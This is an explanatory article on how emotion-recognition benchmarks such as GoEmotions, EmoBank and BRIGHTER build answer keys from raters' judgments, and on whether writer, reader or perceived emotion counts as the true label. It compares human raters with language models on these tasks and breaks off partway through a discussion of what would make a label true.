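# Subjectivity in emotion labelling and the validity of emotion benchmarks

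## How raters' judgments become a benchmark's answer key

Emotion recognition programs label a piece of writing with one or more emotions, such as anger or relief. The writing might be a tweet, a customer's complaint or a forum comment. Companies use these programs to sort feedback and build chatbots, and researchers use them to measure emotion. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, give the examples of tracking fear during a pandemic and detecting sadness in clinical text.

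Researchers compare programs by running them on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed collection of texts, an answer key with the correct labels for each text, and a rule that turns matches into a score. The answers in the key are usually called ground truth. For some tasks, such as reading a number plate in a photograph, the ground truth comes from outside the benchmark and anyone can look it up. No register lists the emotion of a sentence, so the people who build an emotion benchmark ask readers to supply the answers. These readers are called raters (many papers say annotators), and they often disagree.

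### Names and scales

Before rating begins, a benchmark's builders must decide which answers raters can give. One option is a list of named emotions. The psychologist Paul Ekman identified six basic emotions from facial expressions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and regarded them as innate and common to all cultures. Robert Plutchik proposed eight (joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation) and arranged them in a circle, with similar emotions close together and rings showing intensity.

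The other option is a set of scales. James Russell used two, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). An earlier model by Albert Mehrabian and Russell also includes dominance, or how in control a person feels. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews both options. A rater can use scales to record a mild unease that has no good name, but on valence and arousal alone anger and fear land close together, since both are unpleasant and agitated.

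The choice between scales and categories also determines how disagreement is recorded. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets, one of which is EmoBank, a set of 10,062 English sentences rated from 1 to 5 for valence, arousal and dominance. If one rater gives a sentence a 2 for valence and another gives it a 4, the benchmark's builder can record an average of 3 and a spread. If one rater chooses anger and another chooses disappointment, the builder can't average the labels and needs a vote or some other rule.

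A builder who opts for emotion names must also decide whether a text can have more than one. A single-label scheme gives each text exactly one emotion, while a multi-label scheme allows several. Multiple labels suit a message that is excited, approving and grateful, an example from Alon and Ko's (2021) blog post *GoEmotions*. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) discarded 5,237 texts with two or more emotions in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* because they wanted each text to have exactly one of four emotions.

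### Building GoEmotions

The dataset Alon and Ko were writing about is a good one to follow from start to finish because its makers documented nearly every decision and researchers were still reporting scores on it in November 2026. For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 English comments from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits, and had raters label them using 27 emotion categories plus "neutral".

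Demszky and colleagues wanted a finer scheme than Ekman's, which has only one positive emotion. They started with emotions that psychologists had found in people's responses to short videos. They then ran two pilot rounds, on 3,000 and 2,000 comments, in which raters could also suggest missing emotions, and revised the list after each round. They removed boredom, doubt, indifference and calmness, among others, because raters seldom chose them, agreed poorly on them or could hardly detect them in text. They added emotions including desire, pride, relief and remorse. Alon and Ko put the number of candidates at 56. The final 27 comprise 12 positive emotions, 11 negative and 4 ambiguous (confusion, curiosity, realization and surprise). Demszky and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement in the finished dataset comes from the choice of list, since low agreement was one reason for removing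 an emotion.

The GoEmotions team also removed offensive material and kept only comments with 3 to 30 words, counting punctuation marks as words. They then used a model trained on about 2,200 pilot comments to predict the emotion of each remaining comment, and removed some of those with common emotions. The mix of emotions in GoEmotions therefore differs from the mix on Reddit.

The dataset's 82 raters were all native English speakers from India. Demszky and colleagues list this as a possible source of bias, but they cite earlier work which found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions. That work concerned tone of voice, so the finding may not carry over to the slang and in-jokes of an American website.

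Each rater saw a comment's text without its subreddit or author, next to a table of the emotions with definitions, examples and some emojis. The instructions were to identify the emotions "expressed by the writer of the text", tick as many as the rater was reasonably confident about, and choose neutral if unsure of any. *Emo Pillars* (2025), a project on emotion classification with and without context, cites an earlier analysis of GoEmotions in which more labels fitted a comment when the reader had no context. Demszky and colleagues found that raters agreed most on emotions with obvious verbal cues, such as "thanks" for gratitude, and least on emotions like grief and nervousness, which writers tend to leave implicit.

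Three people rated each comment. If no two of them agreed on any label, two more people rated it. In the end, 94% of comments had at least one label chosen by two or more raters, and 31% had one chosen by three or more.

The agreement behind the first of these figures is much weaker than the near-unanimity it suggests. The figure includes comments on which the first three raters shared no label and two raters matched only once there were five. It also counts a match on one label even where the raters differed on everything else. Inoshita and colleagues applied a stricter test to the same ratings and found that all raters had selected the same emotion on 13.6% of comments. On 6.3%, no two raters shared any label.

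### From ratings to gold labels

Aggregation turns several raters' choices into one recorded answer, the gold label. For their main experiments, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater chose, then dropped every comment with no labels left. They randomly split the remaining 54,263 comments into 43,410 for training models, 5,426 for tuning them and 5,427 for the final test.

This rule requires only two votes, whether three or five people rated the comment, so a gold label can be one that most raters did not choose. If two of five raters ticked neutral and two others ticked annoyance, the key holds both. Other rules are reasonable too. Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, also required two votes, but first discarded any comment that even one rater had marked as unclear, then removed neutral and the rarest emotions. Their key, built from the same ratings,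 has 22 emotions and 36,930 comments.

The 2020 paper includes the sample comment "This caught me off guard for real. I'm actually off my bed laughing", with the labels surprise and amusement. The individual ticks and the model's answer in this table are invented, but the ticks lead to the published labels.

| Emotion | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Gold label? | Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
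| Amusement | yes | yes | no | yes (2 votes) | yes | hit |
| Surprise | yes | no | yes | yes (2 votes) | no | miss |
| Excitement | no | no | yes | no (1 vote) | yes | false alarm |
| The other 25 | no | no | no | no | no | correctly left out |

No two of these raters chose the same set of labels, but the comment still counts toward the 94%. If rater 3 had not ticked surprise, the key would hold only amusement and the model would have missed nothing. The key also leaves out the single vote for excitement, so a model that returns excitement gets a false positive, just as it would for grief, which no rater chose.

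### From gold labels to a score

Scoring begins with one emotion at a time. For amusement, a researcher goes through the whole test set and counts the hits, the false alarms and the misses. Precision is the share of the comments the model flagged as amused that are amused according to the key. Recall is the share of the comments marked as amused in the key that the model found. F1 combines the two:

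F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Demszky and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on the GoEmotions training comments. On amusement, it had a precision of .70 and a recall of .94, which gives an F1 of .80. On surprise, it had a precision of .40 and a recall of .66, for an F1 of .50.

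Macro-F1 is the plain average of these F1 scores over all the emotions, so each emotion has the same weight, however rare. In 2020, BERT's macro-F1 was .46 across the 28 categories, with F1 scores ranging from .86 for gratitude to 0 for grief. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that, among training comments with exactly one label, 12,823 are neutral and 39 are grief. The test set is an eighth the size of the training set, so it should hold about 1,600 such neutral comments and five such grief comments. Those five or so count as much in macro-F1 as the 1,600, so a few raters' decisions about them can shift the overall score.

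Demszky and colleagues also merged the 27 emotions into Ekman's six, keeping neutral as a separate label, and BERT's macro-F1 rose to .64. With only positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, it reached .69. The worked example shows one source of the gain. Amusement and excitement both become joy in the six-emotion grouping, so the model's false alarm disappears although its answer has not changed, but the model still misses surprise.

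### Scores in 2025 and 2026

On the full set of 28 labels, progress since 2020 has been modest. *Emo Pillars* (2025) reached an F1 of .55, which it reports as the highest known, by training RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the project's own emotion data and then on GoEmotions. Two papers from 2026 report lower scores. Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, obtained .45 with a fine-tuned T5 model and .26 with a small open chatbot model that had no training on the task. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports .50 for a modified BERT.

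The workshop paper also shows that a score can change a lot with no change in the model. A multi-label classifier gives each emotion a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the emotion counts as present. The paper's plain BERT scored .31 with the default cut-off of one half and .45 with a separate cut-off tuned for each emotion. That difference is larger than the gain from .46 in 2020 to .55 in 2025, so small gaps between published GoEmotions scores deserve little trust unless the cut-offs match.

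Results are similar with fewer emotions. In 2026, Ciani and colleagues trained small classifiers on the numerical representations from twelve recent text encoders, without fine-tuning the encoders. Their best score on the six emotions plus neutral was .60, below the .64 that BERT reached six years earlier.

A newer and far more general model does not consistently do better. Piccolo and colleagues cut GoEmotions down to joy, sadness, anger and fear. Two encoders fine-tuned on it scored .77 and .78, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, working from instructions alone, scored .56. On BRIGHTER, a collection that includes German social media posts, GPT-6 Luna scored .85 and the encoders about .70. Meinert (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, found that a Llama model without examples did worse than a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a benchmark of several datasets, though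 a few examples in the prompt helped considerably on some datasets.

GPT-6 Luna's .56 is hard to attribute to poor reading, because the same model leads by 14 points or more on BRIGHTER. Piccolo and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned encoder has seen texts from the same source, labelled under the same guidelines, and that in GoEmotions the same 82 people supplied both the training labels and the test key. An encoder can learn their habits, such as where they draw the line between anger and a milder emotion. The size of GoEmotions could also explain the result, since it is by far the largest of the ten datasets in the comparison and fine-tuning tended to do better with more training data. Dataset size is correlated with other differences between the datasets, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

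### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, reliability is how closely the answer key would match one produced by a second group of raters labelling the same comments. Validity is how well a score supports a claim based on it, such as the claim that a program recognises what people feel.

The 94% figure is weak evidence of reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance, which is why researchers prefer coefficients that correct for this. The accuracy of the gold labels is also disputed, since an outside audit classified 30% of GoEmotions as mislabelled. But calling a label wrong requires a standard for what would make it right, and the way GoEmotions was made doesn't settle that standard. The instructions referred to emotions the writer expressed, but the labels came from 82 readers in another country who knew neither the writer nor the forum, and the answer key records any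 emotion that at least two of them chose for a comment. It is therefore unclear whether the key represents what the writers felt, what their words convey to readers in general, or only how these particular readers responded.

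## Whose emotion a label describes

An emotion label could describe what the writer felt (felt emotion), what readers think the writer felt or expressed (perceived emotion), or what the text makes its reader feel (evoked emotion). *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) also separates what a writer feels from what the writer expresses, since expression is an attempt to share a private state. A shop assistant who types "So sorry to hear that!" to a rude customer expresses sympathy and may feel only irritation. The customer may take the message as sarcasm and get angrier.

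*Readers vs. Writers vs. Texts* (Buechel and Hahn, 2017) illustrates the differences with the headline "Italy defeats France in World Cup Final". The journalist who wrote it was presumably more or less neutral, while Italian and French readers may react strongly and in opposite directions.

Suppose three raters label this headline. One thinks about the journalist and picks neutral, an Italian fan picks joy, and a French fan picks sadness. No label has two votes, so the GoEmotions procedure would add two more raters. All three read the headline correctly, but the first labelled the journalist's emotion and the fans labelled their own. A clearer instruction would remove that difference, but it wouldn't make the two fans agree unless it stopped asking about their own feelings. Averaging ratings on a scale wouldn't help either. If the Italian fan rates the headline 5 for valence and the French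 fan rates it 1, the average is 3, which is neutral and matches the label for the journalist but not what either fan felt.

### What the instructions ask for

The GoEmotions raters had to identify emotions "expressed by the writer of the text". *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) defines its target slightly differently, as "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt". The BRIGHTER collection, on which GPT-6 Luna beat the fine-tuned encoders, contains nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages.

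A GoEmotions rater gives a personal reading of what emotion the writer expressed. A rater who took the BRIGHTER definition literally would have to predict what feeling other readers would infer. For example, a rater who sees the sarcasm in "Great, another update" but expects most people to miss it should tick annoyance under the GoEmotions instruction and joy under the BRIGHTER definition. The definition also changes what a vote means. If the target is what most people think, five raters are a small sample of those people, but if it is what the writer expressed, their votes are only evidence about it, and all five could be wrong.

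Probably few raters keep the distinction between the speaker's emotion and the reader's in mind while they label hundreds of texts. Even Muhammad and colleagues, who draw this distinction, explain their multi-label scheme by saying that a text can "elicit" several emotions at once, wording that normally describes emotion evoked in the reader.

In fiction, a label could describe the emotion of more people. The Algerian Arabic part of BRIGHTER consists of sentences from a translation of Mohammed Dib's novel *La Grande Maison*, where "the speaker" could be a character, the narrator or Dib. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) lists several ways a sentence in a story can carry emotion: it can contain an emotion word, imply a character's state, provoke emotion in the reader, or matter only because of where it comes in the plot. Guidelines have to specify which of these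 count, but according to the paper they rarely do so explicitly.

Štajner (2021), in *Exploring Reliability of Gold Labels for Emotion Detection in Twitter*, compared the labelling procedures of 13 earlier datasets. Raters judged the writer's emotion in two of them, a speaker's in three (film subtitles and dialogue), the reader's in one, and the emotion of the text itself, without reference to any person, in four. Štajner could not tell from the papers which of these raters judged in the other three.

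*Persona-E²* (2026), a dataset of reactions to short descriptions of events, asked raters "How would you feel when reading this event?" It also measured each rater's personality and stored the scores with the labels, which makes sense when the answer is supposed to depend on the reader.

### Changing only the question

Buechel and Hahn tested how much emotion ratings depend on whose emotion raters are asked about. They drew 40 sentences from film reviews and 40 from a mixed collection of general English that included news headlines. For each set they ran three surveys with the same instructions except for one phrase. One survey asked raters "what emotion is expressed by the author", another what emotion the sentence conveys, and the third how they themselves felt after reading it. Each of the six surveys had 80 participants, who rated valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales illustrated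 with cartoon figures. Buechel and Hahn discarded about a third of the responses, from participants who had done badly on practice questions with obvious answers.

To measure agreement, they correlated each rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores (1 would be perfect agreement) and calculated the average difference between the two, in points. The table gives both measures averaged over the three scales.

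| Question | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: average gap | General English: correlation | General English: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the author expressed | .53 | 1.41 | .43 | 1.56 |
| What the sentence conveys | .41 | 1.73 | .43 | 1.49 |
| How the rater feels | .40 | 1.66 | .36 | 1.58 |

On the reviews, raters agreed significantly better when asked about the author's emotion than when asked any other question. On general English, the two questions with the highest agreement did not differ significantly. Buechel and Hahn suspect that the reviews are unusual. They came from a website that sorts reviews into positive and negative, and their valence ratings had two peaks, where most collections of text produce one. Readers can easily tell from a snippet with a clear verdict whether a critic liked a film, but perhaps find it hard to feel much about a film they haven't seen.

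Buechel and Hahn call the author question the writer's perspective, but they never contacted any writers. All 80 people in that survey were readers guessing what the writer felt, so the .53 measures agreement about perceived emotion and could be high even if the critics felt something else.

The experiment shows that wording alone can create disagreement, since the 40 reviews were the same each time. But wording doesn't explain all the disagreement, because even with the question fixed, the correlation never rose above .53. In Štajner's study, six trained raters labelled 210 tweets with the emotion of the writer, and two raters typically agreed on about half of them. Štajner then checked all the labels by hand and found that no rater had made errors on more than 1% of the tweets. These errors were mostly the kind a muddled question would produce, such as naming the topic of a tweet instead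 of the writer's emotion. So most of the disagreement remains when raters are trained and know whose emotion they are judging. Untrained raters with vague instructions probably mix up the questions more often, but none of these studies measured how much more.

In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2017) concluded that the reader's perspective was superior, reversing the conclusion they had drawn from their smaller pilot. Five raters judged each of some 10,000 sentences for the writer's emotion, and five judged it for the reader's. The reader question gave the higher average correlation, .63 against .61, though only the difference on valence was significant. It also gave the larger average gap, .39 of a point against .34, which Buechel and Hahn attributed to readers' ratings lying further from neutral.

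However, the reader question changed between the pilot and EmoBank. In the pilot, raters reported their own feelings. For EmoBank, they estimated the emotion a sentence would evoke in an average reader, because Buechel and Hahn wanted a more objective basis for excluding careless workers. This removes much of what makes evoked emotion personal, and it is hard to imagine an average reader of the World Cup headline. EmoBank also gave the raters who judged the writer's emotion a list of linguistic clues, and it used five-point scales instead of the pilot's nine-point scales. Any of these changes could have produced the reversal.

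Whether to label the writer's emotion or the reader's should depend on how the labels will be used, not on which one raters agree on more. A company that wants to know whether its customers are upset needs labels of the writer's emotion, while a forum moderator worried about the effect of a post needs labels of the reader's.

### Readers and the writer's own label

Testing whether perceived emotion matches felt emotion requires first-party labels, which come from the person who wrote the text. One way to get them is to name an emotion and ask people to write about it. For the ISEAR survey in the 1990s, psychologists asked about 3,000 students around the world to describe situations in which they had felt a given emotion. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019), in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, repeated the exercise online and also had readers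 label the emotion in each description.

Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) gave each participant one of seven emotions and a sentence to complete, such as "I felt joy when/because ...". This produced 1,001 descriptions in English (enISEAR) and 1,001 in German (deISEAR), 143 for each emotion. They then removed the emotion word and showed each description to five new people, who chose which of the seven emotions the writer had most likely felt.

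All five readers chose the writer's emotion for 499 of the English descriptions and 505 of the German ones. At least three did so for 782 English and 788 German descriptions, and no reader did so for 74 English and 54 German ones. Agreement varied widely between emotions. In English, all five readers recognised the emotion in 137 of the 143 joy descriptions but only 23 of the 143 shame descriptions. Readers labelled 35% of the English shame descriptions as guilt, and 15% of the guilt descriptions as shame. Readers could hardly have identified the emotion from some descriptions. One participant, asked for an occasion of shame, wrote "when my daughter was rude to my wife", which could as easily be about anger or sadness.

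Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger later built a larger collection, crowd-enVENT, in the same way and presented it in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (2022). It contains 6,600 English descriptions by 2,379 people and covers twelve emotions plus "no emotion". Five readers judged each of 1,200 descriptions, again with the emotion words masked. Readers picked the writer's emotion 50% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing among thirteen options. Two readers of the same description agreed with each other 52% of the time.

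These two figures are close, so by this measure readers differ among themselves nearly as much as they differ from the writer. On the whole, they do not share an interpretation that the writer rejects.

There are exceptions, and they matter for benchmarks. On some descriptions all five readers agreed with one another and not with the writer:

| Description | Writer's label | All five readers |
|---|---|---|
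| "That I put together a funeral service for my Aunt" | pride | sadness |
| "I got a dog for my birthday" | surprise | joy |
| "I was diagnosed with PMDD because it meant I had answers" | joy | relief |
| "Breaking up with my partner" | no emotion | sadness |

A benchmark built from readers' votes would record sadness for the funeral with perfect agreement. That label would correctly describe what readers perceive but not what the writer felt, and no one could detect the error from the ratings.

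Event descriptions are also close to a best case, because their writers set out to explain what caused a feeling. Readers have more trouble with posts that people write for their own purposes. Users of Vent, a social network, tag their posts with emotions, and *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) reports that 84 readers matched the writer's exact tag 11% of the time and its broader category 34% of the time. A trained model predicted the writers' tags slightly better than the readers did, with an F1 (pooled over all emotions) of .18 against .15. The model's answers matched the readers' answers more closely than the writers' tags, with an F1 of .25, which is not surprising since both the model and the readers had only the text to go on.

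Some of the mismatch between writers' and readers' labels is systematic. According to *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022), Kajiwara and colleagues compared the emotional intensity that writers and readers reported and found that readers tended to underestimate it, especially for anger and trust. Averaging over more raters would not remove this error, because it tends to go in one direction. The pattern may differ in other settings. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of staged customer-service chats, also found differences between participants' own labels and those of three outside raters, and the size of the mismatch varied with the emotion.

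### Strangers label 729 social media posts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, roughly balanced by age group, gender (female or male) and race (Black, White or Asian). Each participant uploaded screenshots of at least five posts they had written in the past year and ticked every emotion they believed each post expressed, from the 27 GoEmotions emotions plus neutral. This gave 729 posts with first-party labels.

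Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the writer on all three traits, and three differed on at least two. They saw the same screenshots and definitions, and had an extra option for posts they couldn't read. Five language models did the task too: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and scored the result against the writers' labels, averaging over the emotions.

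| Group | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched raters | .38 | .29 | .32 |
| Unmatched raters | .36 | .24 | .28 |
| Language models | .38 | .50 | .40 |

The models' lead comes entirely from recall. They identified half of the emotions that the writers had ticked, while matched raters identified fewer than a third, and the models' choices were wrong no more often. Matched raters did as well as the models or better on grief, sadness and curiosity.

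Voting probably accounts for part of the human shortfall. When three people choose freely from 28 labels, it can easily happen that no two of them share a label, and an empty answer scores zero. On individual posts, the median F1 was 0 for the unmatched raters' vote, .29 for matched raters and .40 for models. When Li and colleagues scored raters one by one, the gap between the two human groups nearly vanished, with an average F1 of .30 for matched raters and .28 for unmatched ones. The models agreed with one another more than people did, so voting would have lowered their scores less.

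The two-point advantage is statistically significant but small, and it's not clear that it holds elsewhere. In crowd-enVENT, readers of the same gender as the writer recognised the emotion 51% of the time and readers of another gender 50%, and being close in age also made little difference. Perhaps matching readers to writers helps more with social media posts, which rely on shared references, than with descriptions that spell out the event. Telling the models the writer's age, gender and race had a statistically detectable effect on F1, but the median stayed at .40.

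Li and colleagues also read the posts with the best and worst scores. Strangers did well on posts that contained "happy" or "thank you", or that signalled confusion with a direct question. They did badly on posts like "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove", which the writer had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other failures came from Reddit discussions, where the rest of the conversation was missing, as it was for the GoEmotions raters.

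These numbers may not carry over to text benchmarks, because 56% of the posts included images and the published averages do not separate those from the text-only posts. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so .40 is weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 could do, though no model can recover something that the post leaves out entirely. The writers also labelled their posts only once, so there is no measure of their own consistency to use as a ceiling for the scores. If they chose again from the 28 emotions a month later, they would probably not choose exactly the same ones.

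Li and colleagues conclude that third parties fail to capture writers' private states, but they asked writers which emotions a post expressed, not what they felt. This limits the conclusion more than any of the points above. Strictly speaking, the study compares two opinions about expression, the writer's and a stranger's. Some writers may have reported their feelings anyway. Many ticked neutral for posts that contained obvious emotional language, which makes little sense as a description of the words but good sense as a description of their state of mind. If some writers did this, the writers' labels mix answers to two different questions.

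### Whether the writer's report is the true label

If the benchmark is meant to capture felt emotion, there is a strong argument for asking the writer to label the text. A stranger who reads "I love morning classes", an example from Li and colleagues, has to guess whether it is sincere, but the writer knows. The writer also knows if a funeral they describe was a source of pride. More readers can't supply this information if it isn't in the text.

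That authority covers only felt emotion. The shop assistant knows whether "So sorry to hear that!" was sincere, but customers can better judge how it comes across, and only each reader knows what emotion it evokes in them. A writer's label is therefore the wrong standard for testing a program that is supposed to predict how readers will receive a message.

Even people's reports of their own felt emotions can be wrong for several reasons, one of which is that people forget. The writers in crowd-enVENT could choose events from any time in their lives, and in enISEAR 387 of the 1,001 events had happened years earlier. The crowd-enVENT writers were confident in their memories, with average ratings above 4.4 out of 5 for every emotion, but confidence in a memory doesn't show that it is accurate. Many of them described emotions that had lasted for days or weeks, and Troiano and colleagues suggest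 that people may remember longer episodes in more detail.

People also name feelings differently, or name only some of them, so the confusion between shame and guilt may come from the writers as much as from the readers. In the event collections, writers were given an emotion and had to find an event to fit it. Someone who had to describe a surprise and wrote about a birthday dog was very likely also happy. Readers who chose joy contradicted the recorded label but may have been right about the writer. Using a single label for each text makes the two answers look incompatible.

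People also sometimes misrepresent what they felt, or whether the event happened at all. Writers for crowd-enVENT earned £0.50 for each description, and one of them completed 33 questionnaires. Some may have run out of experiences and made up a typical one. Troiano (2023) acknowledges in the dissertation *Where are Emotions in Text?* that nothing guarantees the events took place. The researchers asked the writers whether they had really lived through the events but could not check the answers. Li and colleagues kept labels that looked spurious because no outsider can verify what a writer felt.

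Labels that writers produce without being asked can be worse. Researchers often collect tweets that end in a hashtag such as #fear and treat the hashtag as the writer's emotion. Štajner's 210 tweets came from a dataset of this kind, with 35 for each of Ekman's six emotions. Once the hashtags were removed, none of the six raters chose the hashtag's emotion for 42% of all the tweets and 71% of the fear tweets. Among the fear tweets that every rater had labelled as something else, Štajner found only five with any sign that the writer was afraid. In five others fear was the topic, as in a quotation about courage, and in another five the writer seemed to want to frighten certain readers. One tweet reported dirty underwear on the floor of a men's room, and all six raters chose disgust. These writers were using a hashtag as people normally do, to mark a subject or make a joke, rather than to report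 their own emotion.

A better method is to ask writers promptly what they felt. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes a competition whose answer key consists of writers' own ratings. Service-industry workers in the United States wrote essays and lists of feeling words over several years, and each text comes with its writer's rating of valence and arousal. Rating each text should leave less room for forgetting than recalling a feeling from years ago, and a worker who can't tell shame from guilt can still rate a bad day as unpleasant. The ratings still depend on the workers' honesty and on whether different people mean the same thing by a 4.

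## Whether an emotion label can be true or false

Asking writers promptly gives better evidence of what they felt, but it assumes that each text has one right answer. Many labelling researchers reject that assumption. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and blamed a "positivistic fallacy" for leading people to dismiss disagreement as technical noise. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, went further and wrote that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative".

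These researchers rarely set out their reasoning as premises and a conclusion. Applied to emotion labels, it comes to roughly this:

1. Competent, attentive raters disagree about the emotion in the same text.
2. None of them is mistaken.
3. If there were one fact about the emotion in the text, at least one of them would be mistaken.
4. So there is no one fact about the emotion in the text.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who believes in a single fact has to reject one of them.

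### What disagreement shows on its own

Competent, attentive raters disagree. Štajner's six trained raters typically matched on about half of the tweets, and very few of their labels were accidental errors. But some apparent disagreement is only a result of how blanks are counted. For *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, three research assistants labelled 1,677 passages of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, and one of them supplied an emotion for only 184. That rater's agreement with one of the others, measured by macro-F1, was .08 when blanks counted as judgments that no emotion was present, and .39 on the 184 passages alone.

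Disagreement about an emotion label does not show that there is no fact about which label is correct, because people also disagree about questions that have one correct answer. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of .29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each patient either had ischaemia or did not, so people presumably disagreed because the recordings are hard to read. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) claims that often several answers are correct, and that people still disagree even where only one is. The ratings alone can look the same whether one answer is correct or several are.

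Emotion in text can be hard to read in the same way. If someone posts "Great, another update", one reader may pick joy and another annoyance, but the writer was either pleased about the update or not. One of the readers is therefore wrong about how the writer felt, even if both are competent.

### Whether nobody is mistaken

The claim that none of the raters is mistaken needs evidence beyond their competence and attention. A competent, attentive rater can still make an excusable error, just as a careful jury can convict an innocent person.

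Aroyo and Welty showed people a sentence linking gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, and asked which medical relation the sentence expressed. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both answers looked reasonable, and neither experts nor laypeople could tell which of the two a sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that the sentence has no one true interpretation.

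If experts can't settle which relation a sentence expresses, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. The sentence may simply not specify the relation that closely. In that case, it is a fact that the sentence leaves the relation open, and everyone who chose one went beyond the words. "I can't believe she came" works similarly. The speaker could be delighted or appalled, so a reader who marks it as unclear describes the words better than one who picks joy or anger. GoEmotions raters could mark a comment as very unclear, and did so in 3,411 of 211,225 judgments (1.6%). Perhaps few comments are unclear, or perhaps people settle on one reading without noticing the other.

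The claim that no rater is mistaken is safest when raters report their own reactions. The Italian and French fans were both right about the World Cup headline because each label states a fact about a different fan. In such cases the third premise fails. If the raters are judging what the writer felt, their labels can conflict about a single fact, but then there is no reason to assume that nobody is wrong. The argument is most likely to work for expressed emotion, which is neither the writer's private state nor the rater's own reaction.

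### Labels that do not conflict

Even when raters judge the same fact, different labels show that someone made a mistake only if the labels can't all be true. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be true.

Mixed emotions are the simplest case. The two assistants who labelled most of the Hemingway passages could give each passage up to three labels. Their first labels matched on 42% of the passages, but they shared at least one label on 62%. A rater who leaves out an emotion hasn't necessarily rejected it. Someone who ticks only anger may have a narrower idea of disgust than a colleague who ticks both, or may want stronger evidence before adding a second label.

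Fear and anticipation are harder to reconcile. When one assistant chose fear, the other chose anticipation about one and a half times as often as usual. Each assistant used the two labels together less often than chance would predict, so they seem to have treated them as alternative readings. But an old man watching for sharks can be both afraid and expectant, in which case the labels would record which emotion each reader noticed.

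Emotions also come in degrees. Two people can agree on a man's height but disagree on whether he is tall. Similarly, two readers can find the same slight irritation in a message but disagree on whether to call it anger. In the English part of BRIGHTER, raters scored each emotion from 0 to 3, and they disagreed far more about whether fear or anxiety was present than about whether anger was. Among raters who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength varied much less between emotions. Different thresholds for counting an emotion as present probably explain some of the disagreement about presence, but nobody has measured how much.

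Some conflicts remain. Joy and annoyance at the same update are hard to combine, and it may be unclear from the post which one it expresses. At most, the argument shows that some texts have no single right label, and most researchers who discuss it claim no more than that. Plank accepts that assuming a ground truth makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that a ground truth may be missing because the task is too vague or because reasonable people who fully understand it still differ. Clearer instructions can fix a vague task, so only disagreements that remain after that support the claim that a text has no single right label.

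### What would make a label true

Even if the argument fails for most texts, someone who thinks labels can be true still has to explain what makes them true. There are four main answers.

On one view, an emotion label is true if it matches what the writer felt. This fits ordinary speech, where "she's angry" is a claim about her. It also explains how all readers can be wrong, as they were about the writer who took pride in organising a funeral. Li and colleagues relied on something close to this view when they scored strangers' labels against those of the people who wrote the posts. The view is hard to apply to fiction, where the author need not feel what a character feels, and to any text whose writer can no longer be asked.

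Another answer is that the label "angry" is true of a text if suitable readers would take the text as angry. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if things have it because they would produce a certain response in suitable observers under suitable conditions. On a common account of colour, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with normal sight in daylight. Similarly, a joke is funny if the right audience would find it funny. These properties depend on people, but an individual can still be wrong about them, as someone looking at the tomato under a green lamp can be wrong about its colour.

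BRIGHTER's definition comes close to this, since it appeals to what most people think. If it is right, asking readers is the correct method, not a substitute for asking the writer. But it is hard to say which readers are suitable and how much they should know. The readers of a Reddit comment could be forum regulars who have read the whole thread or Indian raters who have seen only the comment, and the two groups may well respond differently.

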